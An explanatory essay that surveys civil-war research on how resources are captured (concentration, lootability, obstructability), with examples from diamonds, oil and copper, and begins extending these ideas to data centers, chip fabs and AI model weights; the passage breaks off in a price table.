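# Concentration, lootability and obstructability: how easily a resource can be captured, from diamonds and oil to data centers, chip fabs and AI model weights

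## Why the study of civil war sorts resources by how they can be captured

Researchers use three criteria, concentration, lootability and obstructability, to describe how easily someone can capture the value of a natural resource. Concentration is whether the resource lies in a small area or across a wide one. Lootability is whether people with little money and no training can carry it off. Obstructability is whether a few people can stop it on its way to buyers. The criteria come from the study of civil war, where they help explain why diamonds from river gravel have funded rebel armies while offshore oil mostly funds governments. They were designed for natural resources, but the questions of who could seize something and who could shut it off also arise for the assets on which artificial intelligence (AI) depends, such as data centers and computer files.

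### Rent and the resource curse

In economics, rent is the income from a resource above what it costs to produce, counting a normal return on capital as part of the cost. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $20 to find, pump and ship, including that return. The other $50 is rent. If someone seizes the $50 but leaves the producers their $20, the oil keeps coming. Rent is therefore a better target for force than wages or ordinary profits, which stop when the people who earn them quit working or leave.

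Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, defines the resource curse as the perverse effects of natural resource wealth on a country's economic, social or political well-being. The term first appeared in print in 1993, but the suspicion is much older. David Ricardo, who helped develop the modern idea of rent, remarked in 1817 that Spain and Portugal owned the mines and were nearly the poorest countries in Europe. In the 1970s scholars of the Middle East proposed a political mechanism, arguing that a "rentier state", which lives on rents from abroad, does not need to tax its citizens and so has less reason to answer to them. Economists still dispute how general the curse is, though Badeeb, Lean and Clark (2017), in *The Evolution of the Natural Resource Curse Thesis*, found the evidence that resource dependence slows growth convincing even after recent challenges.

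### Collier and Hoeffler's claim

Research on resources and war began with a wave of conflicts in the 1990s in countries such as Angola, Sierra Leone, Liberia and Cambodia, where fighters seemed to live off diamonds or timber. The economists Paul Collier, then at the World Bank, and Anke Hoeffler, at Oxford, proposed studying rebel groups roughly as economists study firms. They argued that many people have grievances but very few can pay an army. *Economic Causes of Civil Conflict* (Collier 2000) compares the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla force with about 12,000 members and about $700 million a year from drugs and kidnapping, with the Michigan Militia, which never grew beyond a handful of part-time volunteers and was "probably broke".

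Why should raw goods in particular pay for rebellion? Collier (1999), in *Doing Well out of War*, gave several reasons. Primary commodities (raw goods such as coffee, copper and oil) travel to port along long routes that usually start in the countryside, and an armed group can demand payment anywhere along the way. They are generic, so a buyer abroad can't easily tell whose coffee it is. And their production does not depend on the "complex and delicate networks of information and transactions" that manufacturing needs, so it survives a good deal of extortion. In the later paper Collier added that the assets involved last a long time and stay where they are. Once a company has sunk a mine shaft, working it makes sense even if rebels take much of the expected profit. (Strictly, the rebels can then take more than the rent. They can also take the return on money that the company has already spent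 and cannot get back, at least until the company has to decide whether to invest again.)

The statistical claim came in several versions, and the published one is in Collier and Hoeffler's *Greed and grievance in civil war* (2004). They listed 79 civil wars in 161 countries between 1960 and 1999, counting a conflict as a civil war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year in combat and each side suffered at least 5% of the deaths. They divided the period into five-year episodes and tested whether a country's characteristics at the start of an episode, or just before it, predicted the outbreak of war during it. They measured natural resources by dividing the value of primary commodity exports by gross domestic product (GDP).

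With everything else at its average, a country with no such exports had about a 1% risk of a war starting within five years, while a country with exports worth 33% of GDP had a risk of about 22%. Above that share the risk fell, perhaps because a government as rich as Saudi Arabia's can afford to make rebellion hopeless. The model allows for this rise and fall by including both the export share and its square. In the first regression their coefficients are 18.149 and −27.445, which puts the peak at 18.149 / (2 × 27.445), or 0.33.

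Much of the finding depends on that curve, because in the raw averages, episodes in which war broke out had slightly lower commodity exports (14.9% of GDP) than peaceful ones (16.9%). Collier and Hoeffler noticed that the peaceful episodes tended to lie well below or well above the middle of the range. The estimates also changed between versions. In 2000 Collier had put the peak at 26% of GDP, where the risk of war was 23%, compared with 0.5% for a country with no commodity exports. The risk at the peak is nearly the same in both papers, but the ratio of highest to lowest risk fell from 46 to 22.

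Fearon (2005), in *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, thought the claim might be the most widely reported result of any cross-national statistical study of civil conflict. Newspapers took it to be about gems and drugs, but he pointed out that the World Bank figures behind it include neither. They mainly measure oil and cash crops such as coffee and wheat. A group can make large profits from these only if it controls a national system of production or distribution, which rebels usually don't. Fearon also found the correlation fragile. He thought the underlying theory, that easier money for rebels means more wars, was probably right, but that the export share is a poor measure of how easily rebels can get money.

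*The Frightful Inadequacy of Most of the Statistics*, a critique from the London School of Economics, objects that Collier and Hoeffler had no evidence of what rebels actually do, and inferred extortion from a correlation between war and exports. That seems a fair criticism of the statistics, but it does not settle whether the mechanism works. Answering that requires looking at how a particular group gets money out of a particular good.

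### Which resources, and for whom

So researchers began to distinguish between the resources that the export share had grouped together. Collier and Hoeffler had already sorted countries by their main type of export and found that only the split between oil and everything else made a significant difference. Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore compiled a new database of diamond deposits and production for *A Diamond Curse?* (2003). They found that diamonds, considered alone, were strongly associated with the outbreak of war, especially secondary diamonds, which lie in river gravel where people can dig them by hand. Their results were more mixed once they added diamonds to standard models of civil war. In *The Geography of "Resource Wars"*, Le Billon asked how a resource's physical characteristics, location and mode of production affect what fighters can do with it. He doubted that greed explained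 much. Most armed groups had lost their foreign sponsors when the Cold War ended and had to live off whatever was nearby.

Diamonds show why it matters who can capture a resource. Ross reports work by Andersen and Aslaksen in which primary diamonds, which lie in rock and need industrial mining, lengthen the time that authoritarian rulers stay in power, much as oil does. Secondary diamonds can shorten it, although the stones themselves are the same. A plausible reading is that a government can fence and tax one industrial mine but cannot police every river bank where secondary diamonds are found, so primary deposits bring the ruler money while secondary deposits can fund the ruler's enemies.

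### What capturability means

Capturability here means how easily someone other than the present holder can take a resource's value or gain leverage by obstructing it. The term covers three separate criteria: concentration, lootability and obstructability. It is not an established variable in conflict datasets.

- Can a taker hold the place where the resource is?
- Can the taker turn the resource into income?
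- Can the taker stop the flow?

Le Billon's distinction between point-source and diffuse resources concerns whether a group can hold the place where a resource is found. Ross's lootability concerns whether the group can earn income from the resource, and his obstructability concerns whether it can block the resource's flow. The answers can differ for the same resource. A few people with explosives can cut an oil pipeline but can't run the oil industry. A rebel band may earn a living from the stretch of a diamond-bearing river it visits, even if it can't hold the whole river.

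Keeping the questions apart also helps avoid confusion over the word "lootable", which Collier and Ross define differently. When Collier called primary commodity exports "the most lootable of all economic activities", he meant that rebels can extort money from them as easily as governments can tax them. Ross uses the word more narrowly, for resources that individuals or small teams of unskilled workers can extract and transport. Copper from a deep mine is lootable by Collier's definition but not by Ross's.

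Economists use a related term, appropriability. Boschini, Pettersson and Roine, in *Resource curse or not*, call a resource "technically appropriable" when its physical and economic features make it likely to cause rent-seeking and conflict, and argue that good institutions can make the same resource less "institutionally appropriable". *A critical survey of the resource curse literature through the appropriability lens* (2017) separates two ideas that the literature tends to blur. Lootability concerns how well a resource can move or otherwise resist appropriation, while the point-source idea concerns how well the state can appropriate it. The survey also reports an approach that puts institutions first, under which coffee may be appropriable in one country and not in another. Any scale based only on the resource itself is therefore limited, because guards, laws and tax offices also affect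 how easily it can be captured.

### Four takers, and the difference between taking and denial

A taker is whoever tries to capture the resource, and four kinds matter here.

Of those who can capture a resource, the incumbent government is the easiest to overlook, because its methods are often legal. It can tax the resource or nationalize it. Ross describes how developing countries expropriated foreign oil companies in the 1970s, capturing rents that had previously gone abroad. A government can do something similar with a technology. In Frieden and Silve's model, an elite that controls policy may appropriate an innovation outright, or let others supply it and tax the rents.

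A faction attempting a coup wants control of the state, which comes with the state's income. It doesn't need to dig or pump anything, because if it wins, it inherits the ministry, the contracts and the staff. Le Billon counts coups in Iran and Venezuela among conflicts with an important resource dimension.

Small armed or criminal groups have to work without the advantages of a state. Separatists are in the same position until they have a state of their own. Collier put the typical rebel organization at 500 to 5,000 fighters and the typical mafia at 20 to 500, and explained the gap by the response each provokes. Rebels who prey on exports are taking the government's own revenue, so they eventually have to fight its army.

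The last kind of taker is a foreign state. It can invade, as Iraq did when it annexed Kuwait in 1990, or act from a distance through trade.

Some attackers want to deny a resource to its holder rather than take the income from it. Denial means destroying or stopping a resource so that its holder loses it, without the attacker gaining what the holder lost. Le Billon gives the example of the Panguna copper and gold mine on Bougainville Island, which for twenty years had provided nearly half of Papua New Guinea's export earnings. At the end of the 1980s a local landowner, Francis Ona, walked out of a meeting at which consultants had rejected his community's claims over chemical pollution. Within days he and other militants blew up electric poles at the site with explosives stolen from the mining company. They demanded $11 billion in compensation, the closure of the mine and secession. The mine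 soon closed, and the war that followed may have killed more than 10,000 people.

Part of that was hold-up, which means demanding payment or concessions under threat of stopping a flow. But the militants also wanted the mine shut, and they achieved that denial, which didn't require knowing how to mine copper. A resource that is nearly impossible to loot can still be very easy to deny, which is one reason not to add the three answers together too quickly.

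### The AI assets, and earlier comparisons with oil

Three assets matter most for the comparison with AI. The first is the compute cluster, a large set of AI accelerator chips, networked in one data center or campus, on which companies train and run AI models. The leading clusters cost billions of dollars and need a steady supply of electricity.

A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips, including the accelerators in the clusters. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on specialized machines and materials from a handful of suppliers.

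Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored in a file. Training them can occupy a whole computing cluster for months, but anyone with access to the file can copy it like any other, and then needs only enough chips to run the model.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare income from AI with resource rents. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do nearly all human work) is more like coal or oil than like the plow or the steam engine. They write that it will take immense capital, that a few players will probably control it, and that states and companies that live on its rents won't need ordinary people for revenue. They expect the effect to be stronger than the resource curse because AI keeps improving and can't be used up.

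The chapter that makes this argument is about how rents affect the incentives of whoever already holds them, and it does not use the point-source distinction, lootability or obstructability. It mentions force only to suggest that surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could leave an uprising with no chance. That point is about the strength of the state, and it would hold whether the state's income came from AI or from oil. The chapter also groups the AI labs, their home governments and the makers of chips, robots and electricity as the few who will have control. An analysis of capture needs to separate them, because someone who steals a file from a lab does not also gain a chip factory.

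*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that computing power, like oil, is scarce, controllable, concentrated and highly useful to economies and armies. By its 2025 figures, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made about 90% of leading-edge logic chips. These shares show how few holders there are, but not whether someone could seize and hold a particular site.

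In the IAPS essay, control mostly means one state's ability to cut off another. Its examples are the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 and the current American export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools. In both cases a foreign state blocks the flow of a resource, which is relevant to obstructability, though the essay does not use Ross's term or discuss what a small group could block. It also does not discuss lootability or model weights.

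## Concentration: point-source and diffuse resources

Concentration concerns how much ground a group must hold to control a resource. A point-source resource comes from a small area that one group can hold, such as an oil field or a deep mine, while a diffuse resource, such as coffee or river-bed diamonds, comes from a wide area. Le Billon (2001), in *The political ecology of war*, combined this distinction with one between resources near the center of power and resources far from it. He used the two distinctions to explain what kind of war people fight over a resource, rather than whether they fight, and called the resulting typology tentative.

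### Le Billon's four types of conflict

A resource's distance from the center of power is partly political. A resource is far if it lies in remote territory along a porous border, but also if it lies among people whom the government has marginalized or who oppose it. Offshore oil can count as near even when it is a long way from the capital, because the state guards it closely and oil companies deal only with the recognized government.

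The two distinctions give four combinations, and Le Billon matched each with a type of conflict. The table shows his cases as he later revised them in *The Geography of "Resource Wars"*, leaving out those involving drugs or fresh water.

| Resource | Type of conflict | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Point, near | Violent struggle for the state, including coups | Algeria (gas), Congo-Brazzaville (oil), Colombia (oil), Iraq–Kuwait (oil), Yemen (oil) |
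| Point, far | Secession | Sudan (oil), Nigeria/Biafra (oil), Chechnya (oil), Angola/Cabinda (oil), Papua New Guinea/Bougainville (copper), Indonesia/Aceh, East Timor and West Papua (oil, copper, gold), Morocco/Western Sahara (phosphate) |
| Diffuse, near | Peasant or mass rebellion, rioting | El Salvador (coffee), Guatemala (cropland), Mexico/Chiapas (cropland), Senegal–Mauritania (cropland) |
| Diffuse, far | Warlordism | Afghanistan (gems, timber), Angola (diamonds), Burma (timber), Cambodia (gems, timber), Democratic Republic of the Congo (diamonds, gold), Liberia (timber, diamonds), Philippines (timber), Sierra Leone (diamonds) |

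The 2001 version also listed Afghan opium under warlordism and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict over fresh water under rebellion, according to a summary on the blog *Ecowar* (2008).

Le Billon argues that rebels who overrun an oil field still need investors and buyers, most of whom want to deal with a recognized government. If the rebels have no other source of money and no region of their own to claim, their best option is to take the capital and become the government. In the Republic of the Congo (Congo-Brazzaville), offshore oil brought in 85% of export earnings, and rival politicians fought over the capital in 1993–94 and again in 1997. President Pascal Lissouba lost the 1997 war after five months, even though he held the state and its oil income, which by this logic should have brought him a quick victory. A large part of the army stayed out of the war, and other soldiers backed the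 former president, Denis Sassou Nguesso. Sassou Nguesso also had oil money, allegedly because the French company that dominated the sector preferred him. Angola's army then decided the war in his favor. Le Billon's typology is right about where the fighting took place, but holding the capital did not give Lissouba sole use of the oil income.

If the oil or copper lies in the home region of a marginalized group, the group still can't work the deposit without investors, but by seceding it can become the recognized government there. In Aceh, at the northern end of Sumatra, a separatist movement formed as companies began to exploit large gas reserves in the 1970s. In its 1976 declaration of independence, the movement complained that $15 billion a year was going to the Javanese. Gas was not the only reason for the movement, since Aceh had been an independent sultanate until the Dutch defeated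 it. Separatists don't need to get any money from the resource during the war, because the prospect of it helps them recruit and makes a small new country look viable.

A group can sell diffuse resources far from the capital without anyone recognizing it as a government. Charles Taylor tried to take Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, in 1989 and failed when international troops intervened. He then lived off timber and rubber from the territory he held and diamonds from neighboring Sierra Leone. Le Billon sees such resources as a fallback for rebels who have failed to capture the state. According to Le Billon (2003), in *Matières premières, violences et conflits armés*, controlling offshore oil wells takes a coup, while a movement as small as Laurent Kabila's in eastern Zaire could hold river-gravel gold mines near a border for many years.

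Many people work the coffee farms and cropland near the center, and conflicts there tend to be about who owns the land and on what terms people work it. An armed group can force people to work for a while by taking hostages, but it can't watch workers over a large area for years, so it eventually needs some cooperation from them. Le Billon's example is the FARC in Colombia, which protected peasants' holdings and guaranteed minimum prices for coca and other crops.

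### Problems with the coding

A typology like this counts as evidence only if someone could classify each resource without knowing what kind of war followed. Several entries suggest that Le Billon did not always classify resources independently of the wars.

The 2001 table lists Congolese gold twice, as a point resource under secession and as a diffuse resource under warlordism. The two entries could both be right, because gold, like diamonds, occurs both in rock that needs industrial mining and in river gravel, and one country can have both kinds of deposit. If so, the only problem is that the table classifies resources by commodity when the type of deposit is what matters. Le Billon's revised version is consistent, since it lists Congo's gold only under warlordism and gold from West Papua, where the big mine is industrial, under secession.

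Marijuana from Casamance, a region of southern Senegal with a long-running separatist war, is harder to explain. The 2001 table lists it under secession, which makes it a point resource. But cannabis is a crop, and Le Billon counts agricultural products as diffuse. *Senegal*, a study of the separatists, describes a war economy "in rags" that depended on a little cannabis and on forest products such as charcoal and cashew nuts. All of these are diffuse, so by Le Billon's rule the case belongs under warlordism. The most likely reason it was listed under secession is that the fighters wanted to secede. The revision doesn't settle the point, because Le Billon dropped all the drug cases together.

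The near/far coding looks even less reliable. Chiapas is on Mexico's southern border, and the Zapatista rebels there rose on behalf of indigenous communities that the government had neglected. Both facts should make its cropland far from the center of power, but Le Billon codes it as near and lists the conflict among the peasant rebellions. He also codes the farmland at issue between Senegal and Mauritania as near, although it lies along the river that forms their border.

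A deeper problem with distance is that if a resource counts as far whenever it lies among people who oppose the government, a region that is trying to secede will almost always count as far. This matters because oil or gas accounts for all five cases under struggle for the state and five of the seven under secession, and only the near/far coding separates the oil and gas cases in one category from those in the other.

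Wars between states also fit the typology badly. In 2001 Le Billon put Iraq's war with Iran and its invasion of Kuwait in the cell for coups, which *Ecowar* found curious, and the revision still lists Kuwait there. Iraq was seeking another country's oil, not trying to take over its own government. The typology is based on distance from a government's own capital, so it has no natural place for a foreign state that tries to seize the resource.

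The reasoning may still be sound. Le Billon says only that resources make some types of conflict more likely, not that oil must lead to coups or secessions. But the table can't test this, both because of the coding and because it lists only conflicts, so a country with oil and no war is left out. A better test would code each deposit from geological and production records before anyone looked at the war. Lujala's work on the location of deposits is closer to this. According to *Natural Resource Types and Conflict Termination Initiatives*, she found more combat deaths where oil lay inside the conflict area and fewer where it lay elsewhere in the country.

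### How economists use "point-source"

Economists took up the same terms to explain why some resource exporters grow more slowly than others. They focus less on where rebels can go than on how many people share the rents. *Mineral resource abundance and violent political conflict*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, describes point resources as enclaves with few links to the rest of a poor economy. It counts plantation crops such as sugarcane, which need immediate processing, as point resources. Rice, maize and some tree crops cost less to start growing, so their rents are likely to be shared more widely.

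In *The Varieties of Resource Experience*, Isham, Woolcock and colleagues (2005) used this idea to classify 90 developing countries by their two largest exports, in most cases for 1985. (Richard Auty, a geographer who helped bring the distinction into development economics, included an earlier version in a book he edited in 2001.) The 45 countries that relied mainly on fuels, minerals or plantation crops formed the point-source group. Another 18 were classed as diffuse because they relied on animals and on crops from small family farms, and nine exported mainly manufactures.

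Coffee and cocoa form a separate group, also with 18 countries, because farmers grow them on both plantations and smallholdings. Smallholders can't move their cocoa trees, and a state marketing board can take much of the rent when it buys the crop. So even a diffuse crop may be easy for a government to capture.

Some of the classifications are odd. Malaysia is classed as diffuse although crude oil was its largest export. Mali and Burkina Faso both exported mainly cotton and live animals, but Mali is diffuse and Burkina Faso is point-source because animals made up a larger share in Mali. Sierra Leone is point-source because of its precious stones and ores, while Le Billon treats its diamonds as a model diffuse resource. Isham and colleagues admit some cases are borderline and say they tried to decide them against their own hypothesis. For example, they classed Botswana as point-source even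 though it has done well. They also built a second measure from 1980 trade data, an index of how far a country's net exports consist of point-source goods.

Between 1957–74 and 1975–97, annual growth per person fell from 3.08% to 0.51% in the point-source countries, but only from 2.03% to 1.60% in the diffuse ones. The link to institutions is harder to see, because the raw averages for institutional quality were nearly the same in both groups (both scored −0.40 for the rule of law).

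Once the regressions control for factors such as income, schooling, language, region and the share of primary exports in GDP, a higher point-source index goes with worse scores on all six measures of institutions, while the diffuse index has no significant effect on any of them. The coefficient for the rule of law is −1.48, so a fall of one standard deviation in the point-source index (0.266, roughly the gap between Angola and Cameroon) goes with an improvement of 0.39 in the rule-of-law score, more than half of that score's standard deviation of 0.68. Isham and colleagues estimate that lowering both this index and the one for coffee and cocoa by one standard deviation would, through better institutions, add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, making a country 19% richer after 25 years than it would otherwise have been.

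This result appears only after controls are added, so it calls for some caution. The causation could also run the other way, if countries with bad institutions export raw goods because nobody will build factories there. Isham and colleagues reply that this might explain why a country exports oil instead of clothing, but not so easily why it exports oil instead of rice. That seems a fair answer. *When does natural resource abundance lead to a resource curse?*, which also follows countries over time, likewise found that point-source resources hold back democratic and institutional development, which in turn holds back growth.

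The mechanism that Isham and colleagues propose matters most for capturability. They argue that a state can capture point-source rents far more easily than diffuse ones, through its ministries, marketing boards or direct purchases. With that income it becomes a rentier state, and can also buy off or repress its critics. Because the incumbent government is the one capturing the rents, their evidence supports the idea that concentration helps incumbents, but we can learn very little from it about rebels.

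### Place, ownership and suppliers

The word "concentration" can refer to place, ownership or suppliers. Le Billon's typology is about place. Ownership can be concentrated even where a resource is not. As Le Billon notes, a cartel under the South African company De Beers largely controlled the production and marketing of rough diamonds, yet Angola's diamond fields spread over a vast territory. Despite the cartel, Angola's rebels sold diamonds through many smugglers and traders. Suppliers are concentrated when only a few firms provide something that producers can't do without, such as drilling equipment or, in AI, advanced chips.

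The same formula works for all three. The Herfindahl index, which competition regulators use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If a country gets its copper from five mines, with 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 percent of output, the index for place is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.28. A hundred equal mines would score 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, and a single mine would score 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal mines that would have the same score, about 3.6 for the five mines.

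Now suppose one company owns all five mines. The index for ownership is 1, though the index for place is still 0.28. An army would have to capture several mines to get most of the copper, but a government could get all of it by nationalizing one company.

Supplier concentration needs to be calculated separately for each input, because an average can hide a critical supplier. If nine of a mine's ten inputs score 0.1 and the tenth, which has a single supplier, scores 1, the average is only 0.19, yet that supplier can stop the whole mine.

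The choice of unit matters more than the arithmetic. An oil field with 200 equal wells scores 1 if the whole field is one site, and 0.005 if every well is a site. For questions of capture, the sensible unit is the area that one force can hold, which depends on the force. Shares of rent are better than shares of output where the figures exist, since a mine that produces 40% of the copper at a loss is worth little to whoever captures it.

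Very different patterns can have nearly the same score. A country with four equal mines scores 0.25, and a country with one mine producing half the output and fifty producing 1% each scores 0.255. A taker who wants half the copper has to capture two mines in the first country but only one in the second, so the largest share is worth giving alongside the index. The index also doesn't measure distance, so two equal mines score 0.5 whether they are next to each other or at opposite ends of the country.

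### Why concentration helps armies and can shut out small bands

Le Billon observes that resources spread over a large territory are easier for rebels to get at, because a smaller area is easier to defend. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 guards surround a mine one kilometer across. The perimeter is about 3.1 kilometers, so they stand about three meters apart. If the same guards were spread over a diamond field of 100 by 100 kilometers, each would have ten square kilometers to watch. A band of 50 rebels would have no chance at the mine, but in the diamond field it would outnumber almost any patrol it met, and it could dig for a week and leave.

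An army of 10,000, by contrast, would find the mine easier to capture than the diamonds. It has to beat the guards at the mine only once to take all of the output, and it can then easily defend the short perimeter. To get all the diamonds, it would have to keep 10,000 square kilometers occupied and deal with the same trouble from small bands that the previous holder had. High concentration therefore makes a resource easier for a strong taker to capture and harder for a weak one, so no single score for concentration can be right for both.

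Angola's civil war shows how both point-source and diffuse resources can fund a conflict. The government had almost exclusive access to the oil fields, which were offshore and out of the rebels' reach. UNITA, the main rebel movement, kept access to diamond fields too widely spread for the government to control fully. Each side had an income that the other couldn't cut off, and the war lasted 26 years.

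Small bands do badly with oil for reasons besides its concentration, though. Most of Le Billon's point resources need heavy investment, and his diffuse resources often need much less, so his categories mix the size of the area with the investment needed to work it. But a rich patch of river gravel may be small enough for one guard post and still need only shovels. Iron ore is a point resource by Le Billon's definition, yet Taylor, whom he counts as a warlord, gained some control over Liberia's iron. Le Billon explains that Taylor had the use of the port of Buchanan and the complicity of neighboring Côte d'Ivoire. A band of 50 would have had neither. A measure of concentration should therefore record only how small the area is, and equipment and skill should count under lootability.

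## Lootability: what can be taken without capital or skill

In a 2003 chapter, *Oil, Drugs, and Diamonds*, Ross defined a resource's lootability as the ease with which "individuals or small teams of unskilled workers" can extract and transport it. He counted drugs, timber, farm crops and river-bed gems as relatively lootable, and oil, natural gas and deep-mined minerals as relatively unlootable.

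The definition of lootability combines ease of extraction, ease of transport, and the need for money and training, which don't always go together. Gold from a shaft two kilometers deep is as easy to carry as gold from a stream, but people with only shovels can't reach it. Timber is harder to transport than to cut. Two people with a chainsaw can fell a large tree, but the log may weigh several tons, and they need a truck and a passable road to sell it. A resource is lootable only if a small team can manage every step, so averaging the steps would be a mistake.

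Lootability depends on the capital and skill needed to extract a resource, not on how well it is guarded. A gravel bed full of diamonds is still lootable with a battalion camped on it, because anyone who got past the soldiers could do the digging. Researchers can therefore judge lootability from geological and production records without knowing what kind of war followed. Le Billon's near/far coding was weak because it required that knowledge.

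### The same stone in two deposits

Ancient volcanic eruptions carried some diamonds up from deep in the earth in pipes of rock. Primary diamonds are still in those pipes. Secondary diamonds were freed by erosion, and rivers scattered them through gravel over long distances. According to *Does Lootable Wealth Breed Disorder?* (Snyder 2004), a miner of river diamonds usually needs only a pick, a shovel, a sieve and hard work. A company working a primary deposit often has to crush a ton of rock or more to get one carat (0.2 grams).

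Diamonds are equally easy to carry once mined, so differences in their lootability come from the deposit. Data that treat diamonds as a single commodity can't measure those differences. For this reason, *Conflict Diamonds* (Gilmore, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2005) records the geological form of each deposit in its worldwide dataset, along with the deposit's coordinates and whether anyone was producing there.

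It is easy to forget that not all diamonds are lootable. Botswana's come almost entirely from industrial mines in rock, so by Ross's definition the country has very little lootable wealth. Snyder cites Botswana, a stable democracy and at the time Africa's leading diamond exporter, as evidence that lootable wealth need not bring disorder, but the country's stability doesn't show whether it does.

The lootability of a diamond deposit depends on the technique needed to extract the stones as well as on geology. Rivers washed many of Namibia's diamonds into the Atlantic, and most of the country's output now comes from ships that work the seabed. These diamonds are secondary, but no one can dig them out with a shovel. Deposits of the same kind can also differ in lootability. By current definitions, the Central African Republic's two major diamond deposits are similarly lootable, but *A sub-national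 scale geospatial analysis of diamond deposit lootability* assesses them with a mapping method that accounts for their location.

### Ross's arithmetic

Lootability affects how much a rebel group gains by capturing a mine. Suppose a mine earns the government R a year. If rebels seize it but can't run it, the government loses R and the rebels gain nothing, so the gap between the two sides' incomes shrinks by R. If they can run it, the rebels also gain R, so the gap shrinks by 2R.

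Suppose the government has an income of 100, including 30 from a mine, and the rebels have an income of 20. If the rebels capture the mine and it stands idle, the government's income falls to 70 and the gap between the two sides narrows from 80 to 50. If the rebels work the mine, their own income also rises to 50, and the gap narrows to 20. The government's income falls from five times the rebels' to 3.5 times in the first case and 1.4 times in the second.

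The arithmetic assumes that the government was collecting all of R and that the rebels can collect all of it too. Neither is likely for a lootable resource. If the government was collecting a share g of the income and the rebels can earn a share k, the gap shrinks by

(g + k) × R

Ross's idle mine has g = 1 and k = 0, and the mine that the rebels can run has g = 1 and k = 1. But people who can easily dig river diamonds can also easily avoid paying tax on them, and Snyder argues that low barriers to entry make it hard for any ruler to monopolize such a resource. If the government was getting 20% of the income from a diamond field (g = 0.2) and the rebels can get 60% by selling through smugglers (k = 0.6), the gap shrinks by 0.8R. It would shrink by more, R, if the rebels merely shut down an industrial mine of the same value. So 2R is a ceiling, and the true figure is probably furthest below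 it for the resources that rebels find easiest to work.

### Who benefits, discipline and separatism

Ross drew several hypotheses from the definition. An unlootable resource should mostly benefit the government, along with the companies and skilled workers who extract it. A lootable one should do more for local people and the poor, and for rebels if they control the area.

He also expected lootable resources to cause discipline problems in whichever army holds them. Soldiers posted on a diamond field can dig for themselves or sell access to others, and their officers will have trouble stopping them, whereas soldiers guarding an offshore platform have little to steal. If this is right, diamond money is worth less to a rebel commander than its amount suggests. *Natural Resource Types and Conflict Termination Initiatives* (2009) offers some support. In it, Le Billon cites his earlier finding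 that governments defeated diamond-funded rebels more easily, which he thought might be because diamond income had damaged the rebels' organization. The finding is also compatible with a simpler explanation, that the governments had diamond money as well.

The third hypothesis is that unlootable resources are more likely to lead to separatist wars. Local people see a company arrive, get few of the jobs and little of the money, and may conclude that they would be better off with their own state. With a lootable resource, they already get some of the income. Le Billon's typology makes much the same prediction, but because investors and buyers want to deal with a recognized government. Aceh's gas and Bougainville's copper fit both explanations, so we can't tell which is correct by counting cases like these.

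If the grievance is about who gets the money, a larger local share of revenue should weaken the case for secession, but it would do nothing about the need for recognition. Revenue sharing could therefore help distinguish the two theories, but its record is poor. Le Billon mentions sharing arrangements in Aceh, Chechnya and Sudan in the late 1990s that the parties either did not respect or found unsatisfactory, and an arrangement that is not honored cannot test either theory.

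### Le Billon's broader definition

In the same article Le Billon uses "lootability" as another word for accessibility, which he defines as how easily an armed group can get revenue from a resource through exploitation, theft, taxation or extortion. A resource is more accessible if it takes little money, technology or labor to produce and has a high price for its volume. It is also more accessible if it is spread over a large area, in rough terrain or near an international border, and if many businesses produce it under the protection of weak or corrupt security forces.

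The two definitions classify onshore oil differently. Ross counts it as unlootable because drilling takes capital and engineers. Le Billon counts it as lootable, like river-bed diamonds, because rebels can steal oil that a company has already pumped, charge the company for protection or kidnap its staff for ransom. He counts only offshore oil as non-lootable. Ross asks whether a small team could produce the oil, while Le Billon asks whether an armed group could make money from it, so they don't disagree about the facts.

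Le Billon's definition is better for estimating a rebel group's income, since ransom money can buy weapons just as mining money can. Ross's leaves out much of what armed groups do. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) describes a militia in eastern Congo, the NDC-R, that in 2017 had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. The militia also raised money without having to dig, by issuing mining permits, taxing mineral output and charging businesses 10% of their turnover, a rate it set to compete with the Congolese state's.

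Accessibility is less useful for explaining why a resource is easy to capture, because it already includes how widely the resource is spread, extortion through blocked transport and the quality of the security forces, and a high score could come from any of these. It also depends on whether an armed group expects to keep taxing the area. In *On the Ends of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues studied Congolese villages after an international military operation had made it permanently impossible for armed groups to tax them. The groups that had taxed and protected these villages turned to violent theft. The villages' resources had not changed, but the groups no longer had a reason to leave villagers anything to tax later.

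Uranium from the Democratic Republic of the Congo does not fit either definition well. Le Billon suggests uranium as an example of an illegal, non-lootable resource, since it mostly comes from tightly controlled industrial mines and international rules restrict the trade. But in 2006 a group of United Nations experts reported that people could dig Congolese uranium by hand, and that nobody controlled the site. Le Billon's category therefore fits most uranium production but not this deposit. He adds that the lack of any control made the uranium "somewhat" legal, though a lack of enforcement does not change what the law prohibits.

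Ross's definition handles extraction better because it can count this deposit as lootable and a guarded deep mine elsewhere as not lootable. But it assumes that there is a buyer. Uranium ore becomes reactor fuel or a weapon only after processing that takes a great deal of capital and skill, and few buyers can do that. A miner who carries out a sack of ore has extracted and transported it, as the definition requires, but may have no one to sell it to. The assumption is easy to miss with diamonds and gold because they nearly always have a buyer.

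### What a kilogram is worth

Value per kilogram shows how much someone can earn from what they can carry. In the table, the 2025 prices of oil and timber come from the World Bank's *Commodities Price Data (The Pink Sheet)* (2026) and the gold price from the World Bank's *commodity price forecasts* (2026). The diamond prices come from the *Global Summary* of the Kimberley Process, an international certification scheme for rough diamonds, which reports production in its member countries. The conversions assume that a barrel of crude weighs 136 kilograms and a cubic meter of logs weighs 800 kilograms.

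| Resource | Average price, 2025 | Value per kilogram | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber (African logs) | $395 per cubic meter | $0.49 | World Bank |
| Crude oil (Brent) | $69 per barrel | $0.51 | World Bank |
| Rough diamonds, DR Congo | $5.01 per carat | $25,000 | Kimberley Process |
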